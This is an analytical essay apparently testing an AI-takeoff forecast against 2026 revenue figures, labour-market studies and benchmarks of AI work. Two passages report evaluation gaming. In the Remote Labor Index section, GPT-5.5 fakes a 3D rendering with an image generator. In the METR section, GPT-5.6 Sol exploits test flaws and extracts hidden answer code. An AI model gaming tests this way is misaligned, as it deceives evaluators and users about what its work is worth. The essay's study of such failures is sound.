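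| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth | Latest annualised figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 12-fold | $81 billion (end of October) |
| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion | $10 billion | Almost 3-fold | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| SpaceX's AI business | $0.8 billion | $7.6 billion | 9-fold | $30 billion (third quarter × 4) |

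Adding up all three rows would count some money twice. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes SpaceX's growth to computing leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, its chatbot Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. When one AI developer rents chips from another, both can count the same customers' money as revenue. The same problem applies to Google and Amazon, because Anthropic buys computing from both. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% and Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%, but neither figure separates AI from other services.

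The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore the cleaner total. Their quarterly revenue rose by a factor of about 5.5 in a year, from about $5 billion to $27 billion. Their latest annualised figures add up to $131 billion, about 0.13% of world output. This corresponds to roughly 0.25% of cognitive tasks under Davidson's conversion.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic calculates its annualised revenue by multiplying the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscriptions, so one busy month can raise the total considerably. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue is even less certain. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Two months later, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly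 stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of about $50 billion, roughly unchanged since the end of September. The two reports cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. The lower figure is more consistent with OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

A commonly used baseline for late 2025 is better supported. It puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.5 billion in December 2025. The table implies about $23 billion a year for the three companies in the third quarter of 2025, so their revenue would have had to grow by about a third by December, which is consistent with their growth before and after. Estimates for the end of 2024 range from $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion, which implies growth of about five- to sevenfold during 2025. Comparisons with 2023 are much less precise, because $131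 billion is 1.3 to 13 times the market estimates that Davidson quoted.

### How long until revenue reaches the trillions

If AI revenue starts at $30 billion in December 2025 and triples every year, it would reach $500 billion after ln(500/30)/ln(3), or about 2.6 years, in mid-2028. It would reach $10 trillion after about 5.3 years, in early 2031.

Revenue then grew faster than this. In late 2026, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI alone was more than four times that of all three companies in December 2025. The quarterly accounts also suggest growth of a little over fivefold a year.

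| Starting point | Growth per year | Years to $500 billion | Years to $3 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, December 2025 | 3-fold | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| $30 billion, December 2025 | 5-fold | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| $131 billion, November 2026 | 5-fold | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| $131 billion, November 2026 | 3-fold | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| $131 billion, November 2026 | 2-fold | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

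If revenue grew fivefold a year, AI companies would be earning $10 trillion by the middle of 2029. There are good reasons to doubt this, and the first is that growth has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose a further 14% in October, but OpenAI's barely moved. If OpenAI's was flat at $50 billion while Anthropic's went from $71 billion to $81 billion, their combined revenue grew by about 8% that month, or 2.6-fold a year. One month is weak evidence, but threefold now seems a more sensible guess than fivefold. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth in its annualised revenue will slow, possibly sharply.

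OpenAI's revenue has stalled partly for reasons specific to the company. GPT-6.2 was poorly received, and some customers have rivals they like better to choose from. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds a reason that could apply more widely, that customers have not increased their spending. Anthropic's growth has depended heavily on finding new customers. Over the year to September, the number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900, almost exactly in step with revenue. Growing by the same multiple again would require about 150,000 such customers. At some point, growth has to come from existing customers shifting money from payroll to AI, which is a much bigger decision than buying software.

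Computing power is another limit. The world's stock of AI computing was growing about threefold a year, so revenue can grow fivefold only if each chip earns more every year. Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of what it is preparing for. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The latter averages a little over $100 billion a year, which is more than the company currently earns. A company expecting trillions in revenue by 2030 would presumably need much more computing, but it could still sign contracts for that later.

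### Why revenue is a poor gauge of capability

Davidson's conversion values work at the wages people earned for it, whereas AI companies earn only what they charge. The two would match only if AI cost as much as the people it replaced, in which case few employers would bother to switch. The cheaper AI is, the more work lies behind each dollar of revenue:

| AI's price as a share of the pay it replaces | Pay for the work behind $131 billion of revenue | Share of cognitive tasks |
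|---|---|---|
| 100% | $131 billion | 0.26% |
| 10% | $1.3 trillion | 2.6% |
| 5% | $2.6 trillion | 5.2% |
| 1.3% | $10 trillion | 20% |

The true ratio of AI's cost to that of human labour must vary enormously from task to task, and company accounts do not show it. AI could quite possibly cost 5% or 10% as much as people for work such as translation or routine programming, so AI revenue in late 2026 could correspond to several per cent of cognitive tasks. It could hardly correspond to 20% unless AI cost, on average, little more than 1% as much as people.

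Competition pushes AI prices towards the cost of running the models rather than their value to customers. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, even excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Customers keep most of any further saving from AI. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. That effect is modest, but the cost of a given capability keeps falling. If the price of a task falls by two-thirds in a year, customers must buy three times as much to keep revenue level.

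Other errors could make the shares in the table too high. Some revenue does not replace paid labour, such as subscriptions from people who ask a chatbot for recipes or company, and payments from advertisers to reach them. Much of the industry's revenue may also come from within the technology sector. SpaceX's filing does not list its customers' industries or how much of its revenue comes from outside technology, and Craig Moffett, quoted in EconoTimes, argues that spending on this scale needs customers outside the sector. If only half of the $131 billion paid for work that people used to do, every share in the table would halve.

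Adoption matters most, because revenue counts only what customers have bought. A company that could hand a department to AI within a year but has not started adds nothing to AI revenue. Companies have some practical reasons to wait. Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, that insurance may not cover the resulting liabilities, and that human reviewers may not keep up. Automating only part of a job is also hard. Davidson points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the tasks in a job are closely connected and that businesses have usually taken decades to reorganise around partial automation. An AI that can do a third of an accountant's work may therefore sell poorly until it can do nearly all of it.

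Revenue also does not reflect systems that laboratories do not sell. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model well ahead of anything it sold. Davidson raised the possibility that a laboratory might prioritize improving its best systems over deploying them in the economy if it thought it could automate its own research.

One cause of low revenue, a shortage of chips, does affect capability as Davidson defined it, because readily automating a task requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss partly because it had to buy computing on short contracts at much higher prices. A job that AI could do if there were enough chips does not yet count towards the 20%.

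### Productivity, output and jobs

AI use could have had only a small effect on world output by 2026. A business that pays for AI records the payment as a cost, so output rises only to the extent that the business produces more or frees people to produce something elsewhere. Even if each dollar spent on AI yielded five dollars of benefit, which is a generous assumption, $131 billion of revenue would mean about $650 billion of extra output, or 0.65% of the world total. That gain would be spread over several years in which the economy would have grown by around 3% a year anyway, so statisticians would struggle to separate it from ordinary variation in growth.

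Spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, several times what Anthropic and OpenAI earned. This spending adds to measured output while construction lasts, whether or not the finished systems ever replace any work. A country building many data centres can therefore report strong growth that has little to do with automation.

Studies of individual workers can detect smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, with official records of their pay and hours. It reports that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. It found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

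*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, also from 2025, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found a less reassuring result for young workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The two papers' results are compatible if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners before they cut anyone's pay or hours. But other causes are hard to exclude, because the technology industry had hired heavily during the pandemic and was cutting back in the same years.

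Neither study provides much evidence about the AI of late 2026. The Danish data end in 2024, when the main AI companies' revenue was about a twentieth of its later level. The American data end in mid-2025, before coding agents and other systems that work for hours unsupervised were widely used. If AI's effect on employment has grown even roughly as fast as its sales, these results are badly out of date.

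### What small effects imply for the span

Davidson expected AI's use to spread over about ten years where its capabilities took three, so he would have predicted small effects on output and jobs in 2026 even if AI had crossed the 20% threshold a year earlier. Small effects would also be expected if AI were still well short of that threshold. They therefore do little to show which case is true, and on their own they don't support a long span.

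On Davidson's view, the absence of a large economic effect is still mild evidence that AI systems capable of disempowering humanity are not imminent. He put only about a 15% chance, which he called especially non-robust, on such a system being developed before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the economy. He thought developers would be trying hard to make money from AI, and that $3 trillion corresponded to AI doing just 6% of cognitive tasks, whereas a system that dangerous could probably do more than 85%.

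The AI Futures Project's forecasts give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. AI revenue could not plausibly reach $3 trillion by then, but AI's total benefit might if it is five times revenue. It would have to rise 4.6-fold from $650 billion, which takes about a year at fivefold annual growth and 17 months at threefold. Davidson thought it unlikely that AI this capable would arrive before the benefit reached $3 trillion. But he named a rapid takeoff as the first way this could happen, so someone who already expects one has little reason to be troubled by weak economic data.

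Revenue provides a little more evidence about when the span began. Suppose AI crossed the 20% threshold at the start of 2025. Work worth $10 trillion a year could then have been profitably automated within a year, yet the main AI companies were earning around $5 billion. Two years later they were earning $131 billion. If AI cost 5% of the pay it replaced, full use would have brought in $500 billion, so organisations were automating at most about a quarter of the work they could have. That is possible, given how slowly businesses adopted computers, but it would mean that a great many of them passed up large and readily available savings. They would have passed up less if AI crossed the threshold in late 2025 or 2026, or had not yet crossed it. For any given date of full automation, a later start means a shorter span.

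## Tests of how much paid work AI can do

The length of the span depends on when it began, but nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. An early reader of the 2023 report asked on a public forum whether anyone had estimated this share or tracked how it was changing. The only figure anyone offered was the simulation's own forecast, which reaches 1% in about 2029 under the default settings and can't be used to test the simulation's accuracy.

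The amount of paid work AI can do is hard to define as well as to measure. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy of Davidson's summary, the economy has no fixed list of tasks, because new ones keep appearing and AI will create some of them. Whether AI can do a task also depends on the price.

Two tests are now better measures than revenue of how much paid work AI can do, because they compare AI's output with professionals' work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses complete freelance projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter tasks from a wide range of office jobs.

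| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI |
| Material | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, with 220 used for the main results |
| Average human time | 29 hours (median 11.5) | About 7 hours |
| Average cost of human work | $633 (median $200) | About $360 |
| What counts as success | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the professional's | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie |
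| Best score at launch | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (autumn 2025) |
| Latest score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 84.9% (April 2026) |

### Complete freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each sample includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the freelancer's finished product. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

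The AI gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch the graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but graders agree easily when almost all the work fails. Nearly half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

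Scores rose quickly in 2026:

| Date | Best system | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That month, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for the same model. Part of the increase since launch came from a better set-up, which let the AI work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs while a second AI criticised its drafts. Improvements like these count towards Davidson's measure because he gave organisations a year to adapt their work to AI.

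The November figure is less certain because Anthropic published it about its own model, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* doesn't identify the graders, and AI graders can be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on older models passed about 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a bathroom with an image generator, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file. However, there is no obvious sign of inflated grading in Anthropic's table, because its score for Fable 5.1, 17.9%, is close to the human verdict on Fable 5. With only 240 projects, chance could still move a score of 41% by about six points either way.

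### Office tasks from 44 occupations

For GDPval, OpenAI chose the highest-earning occupations among those that were mostly digital in each of the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts from the same occupation then compared AI and human responses to each task without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time.

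Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original GDPval study, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 23 April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the GPT-5.5 result as a record. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report on that model's test results.

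GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval tasks but completed only 6% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks are usually documents, spreadsheets and presentations with detailed instructions, while many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound. OpenAI also published the 220 tasks, so developers could have trained on similar material, whereas nearly all the freelance projects are private.

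The greater length of the freelance projects probably explains less of the difference. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Recent models could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but still failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

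### Why 41% of projects is not 41% of tasks

A 41% success rate could mean that AI always succeeds at some kinds of project and always fails at the rest. Clients could then hand over the first group with little checking. It could also mean that AI succeeds 41% of the time at every kind of project, in which case clients would have to check everything and keep a professional available for the failures. Only the first pattern would let AI replace people across 41% of the work. The results for art and music suggest that the actual pattern is somewhere between the two.

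The score could also understate what AI can do, because one bad step can spoil a project. If every project had ten steps, each equally likely to succeed, an AI that completed 41% of projects would be getting about 92% of steps right. At the launch score of 2.5%, it would already have been getting 69% right. Real projects aren't this uniform, but the calculation shows how a moderate improvement on individual steps can produce a sixteenfold rise in completed projects.

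A client can lose money on an AI system that succeeds quite often. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much and succeeded 41% of the time, a client with a $200 project would spend $150 to save $83 on average. For a $633 project, the average saving would be about $260, so trying the AI first would be worthwhile if checking its work cost less than $110. Actual losses could be smaller, because $150 is the spending limit and clients would learn which jobs to give to AI.

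Davidson also weights tasks by pay, while the headline score counts every project equally. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value ($1,720 out of $143,991). By November, the share of work completed by value was probably closer to the 41% share of projects completed than to the 20% or so that Manus's ratio would imply. That ratio is based on only six successful projects, and more recent models do at least as well on long projects as on short ones.

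The selection of projects is a larger problem. Mazeika and colleagues covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They left out work that involves talking to a client, such as tutoring, and teamwork, such as project management. They also left out back-end programming, which AI does well, because their graders couldn't easily evaluate it. A score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, and 41% may be too low for software work.

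### Turning GDPval into a share of pay

GDPval is easier to convert because Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long it takes to check the AI's work. They describe a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If H is the time to do the task, R the time to review it and w the chance that the AI's version is good enough, then, ignoring the model's own running time:

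human time per task = R + (1 − w) × H

On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes, so AI saves time only if w is above 109/404, or 27%. The table below applies the formula to scores from different dates, counting a tie as good enough and keeping the review time fixed.

| Model | Score | Human time per task | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 463 minutes | 14% more |
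| o3 | 35.2% | 371 minutes | 8% less |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 355 minutes | 12% less |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 321 minutes | 21% less |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 170 minutes | 58% less |

By this formula, a score of 85% removes 58% of the human work. The real saving could be larger, because people get faster at reviewing and can often repair a flawed draft. Many drafts that lost to the professional's version were also usable. When experts re-rated GPT-5's losses, they judged only 29% bad or catastrophic. But catastrophic errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, made up about 3% of the losses, or roughly one in 50 to 60 of all tasks. The formula leaves out the harm such an error would do if a reviewer missed it.

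The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little under 30% of all American wages. OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital. If digital work accounts for 60% to 100% of pay in these occupations, and AI could remove 58% of that work, it would remove work worth 10% to 17% of American wages. The same calculation gives about 4% to 6% for the best model tested in autumn 2025.

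Two adjustments raise this estimate. The list includes only about five occupations per sector, so counting similar office work outside the list would increase AI's share. Davidson's total also excludes pay for purely physical effort, which makes the total smaller and AI's share larger. With both adjustments, the April 2026 result could plausibly mean that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks.

The estimate also assumes that GDPval tasks represent the rest of the digital work in those jobs, which is doubtful. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or conversations with colleagues. They also gave the AI everything it needed in one set of instructions. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. If only half of the digital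 work resembles GDPval tasks, the range falls to 5% to 8% of wages.

A company with a year to prepare could close some of this gap by connecting the AI to its files, writing down what employees know and redesigning the work so that each step is easier to check. Such changes count under Davidson's definition, but neither test measures their effect, because in both the AI starts each job without any preparation specific to the employer.

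### Physical jobs and enough chips

Davidson counts the thinking part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, as cognitive work, but neither test includes it. If this thinking accounted for 40% of all pay for cognitive work and AI could do none of it, AI would have to automate a third of the remaining cognitive work, measured by pay, to reach 20% overall.

AI had made some progress in controlling robots by late 2026. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test in simulated environments, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Controlling a simulated robot is very different from working in a crawl space under a house, but a model doesn't need to control a robot to do a plumber's cognitive work. It could look through a camera and tell a less skilled person what to do.

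The tests also lead to very different estimates of whether the world has enough chips to replace everyone doing the work, as Davidson's definition requires. A GDPval task that would earn a professional $361 cost less than a dollar to run on GPT-5. At that ratio, work worth $10 trillion a year (Davidson's 20%) would need only about $21 billion of AI services. At the ceiling of $150 for an average freelance project worth $633, the same work would need about $2.4 trillion, 18 times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. The chip supply could therefore support automating routine office work, but not a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks if they all needed long, expensive runs.

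### Estimates from usage and job descriptions

Some studies cover far more occupations by looking at how people use AI or by comparing its abilities with descriptions of jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task. In the first edition, from February 2025, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. This shows how widely AI was useful, but the index counts a conversation whether Claude finished the task or only helped with a small part of it. It also misses work that AI could do but nobody has given it.

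*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Davidson's measure because it weights occupations by pay. It compares the skills that jobs need with the abilities of existing AI tools, and estimates that the overlap was worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. This estimate is more than half of Davidson's 20% and predates the models of 2026. Also in 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology, including robots, could in theory automate 57% of American working hours.

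The two figures differ almost fivefold mainly because the studies define capability differently. McKinsey's figure counts activities that technology could perform in principle, whether or not automating them would be profitable. The other study measures overlap in skills, which doesn't establish that AI could replace a person either. These studies make 20% believable for 2025 or 2026, but they can't show when AI reached it.

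Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject weighting tests by shares of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where better AI is especially valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored only 12% on their tasks from such fields. Their approach may suit investors better, but the 20% threshold concerns ordinary work, and most pay goes to people in less difficult jobs.

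### What clients and employers have stopped buying

Freelance markets should react to AI sooner than the rest of the economy, because a client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting jobs without making staff redundant or reorganising. Clients should therefore start using AI for small, separate jobs soon after it becomes able to do them.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed almost 50,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' qualifications and more to their hourly rates.

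Other figures show steeper falls. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the data company Vollna found that Upwork postings fell in 2025 by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. Upwork's management said AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The fall across the whole market may have had other causes, so the entry-level figure may overstate AI's effect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, which suggests some of the lost demand moved to other work.

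Hiring has changed less visibly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) used 34.8 million American job postings and estimated each company's exposure to AI agents from how its share price moved with the use of agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months. The difference was 4.7% after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

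If AI had been able to take over a fifth of cognitive work since the start of 2025, a fall of only 7% in the most exposed freelance categories by March 2026 would be surprising. It is still possible, because lower prices can attract new clients, and some clients may not have known what AI could do. These data also end before the large rise in Remote Labor Index scores.

### Whether AI has crossed 20%, and when

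The case that AI has crossed the threshold rests on office work. By April 2026, AI matched or beat experienced professionals on most of the well-specified tasks in GDPval, which come from occupations that account for more than a quarter of American wages. The work cost very little, and employers would have had a year to supply the missing context. Over the next seven months, the share of complex freelance projects that AI could complete in the Remote Labor Index also rose from about one in twenty to two in five. Giving most weight to GDPval would put the crossing around April 2026, or perhaps in late 2025 if flawed drafts count as usable. If AI has to finish whole projects, the date would fall between July and November 2026, when the best Remote Labor Index score passed 20%.

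The tests may overstate how much paid work AI can do, because much of a job consists of finding out what needs doing, dealing with people and taking responsibility for the result. Each test covers the parts of a job that are easiest to separate from the rest, and neither covers the thinking in physical jobs. If the omitted work is counted, AI might still have been at 5% or 10% in December 2026. It would then be reasonable to expect AI to cross the threshold in late 2027, which is also the date that the central estimate of algorithmic progress gives for Davidson's 1e32 FLOP.

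2026 looks like the most likely year for the crossing, because results on the direct tests improved so much that year and because Davidson's definition ignores slow adoption. The start of 2025 is much harder to defend, because even o3, which OpenAI released that April, would have saved only 8% of the time on GDPval tasks.

The table shows the automatable share predicted from each start date if the rise from 20% to 100% takes three years. It assumes that the share rises in a straight line, but most of the acceleration in Davidson's model comes late, so the figures for the middle of the span are probably too high.

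| AI crosses 20% | Share in December 2026 | Share in December 2027 | Full automation after three years | Span if full automation comes at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 70% | Almost 100% | January 2028 | 3 years |
| October 2025 | About 50% | About 80% | October 2028 | 2.2 years |
| April 2026 | About 40% | About 65% | April 2029 | 1.7 years |
| November 2026 | Just over 20% | About 50% | November 2029 | 1.1 years |
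| Late 2027 | Below 20% | About 20% | Late 2030 | Almost none |

The two dates in 2026 imply noticeably different levels of AI capability at the end of 2027. If a three-year span began in April 2026, AI would have to be able to take over well over half of all cognitive work by then, including much of the teamwork, client contact and physical diagnosis that neither test includes. If it began in November, AI could still be failing at most of that work and be on schedule. A perfect score on either test could not show which date is right, so dating the start more precisely will require tests in which AI works for months inside a real organisation.

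## How much software and AI research work has been automated

The companies that build AI use it to write their own software and do their own research, which is the closest AI comes to working for months inside a real organisation. Davidson expected AI research to be automated before the wider economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research. He thought AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI if 20% of its tasks were automated, and about 1.8 times as fast if 40% were.

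Tests measure what AI can do on set tasks. Company records show how much work staff hand over to AI, and controlled trials show whether using it saves time. AI can do very well on one measure and much worse on another.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known test of AI on software work is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

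chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

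Time horizons have grown from minutes to days. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists that model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, or two working days.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
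|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, but every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for a later fit, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Doubling every 129 days is a sevenfold increase a year, compared with 3.6-fold for doubling every 196 days.

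This was faster than even close observers expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do.

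METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the same tasks. Extrapolating the trend since 2023 from May would put the horizon at about 50 hours by December, more than a working week.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in people's times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

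The same multiple of human time can also represent different increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship between human time and difficulty using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models' time horizons passed through the lower range after 2023, so some of the faster doubling since then may come from measuring progress in human time. The growth from two hours to 16 is unaffected because it is all above 30 minutes.

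Cheating is a growing problem on the longest tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of runs that had passed scoring.

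### Research work that is harder to score

Unlike most research, METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions clear enough for a newcomer and answers that a computer can check. METR warns that its horizons describe what a new hire or outside contractor, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in the time. It also warns that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

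AI systems have improved quickly on tests of research skills whose results can be checked. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Reproducing a paper is a useful part of research, but someone else has already chosen the question and shown that the method works.

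METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

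Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on tasks from its own work, which is largely research about AI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about smaller decisions. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's proposed next step with the human researcher's choice. The Next Web reports that Claude's judgement held up against the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Decisions like these make up much of a researcher's day, but they are easier than designing an evaluation from scratch because the researcher has already set the goal and done the earlier steps.

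By late 2026, AI could do most well-specified research engineering tasks that take a person a day or two. It was still poor at deciding what was worth doing. Those decisions may take up a small share of the hours in AI research, but they determine what the rest of the work achieves.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic stated in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). The company had put the share at 80% earlier in the year. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

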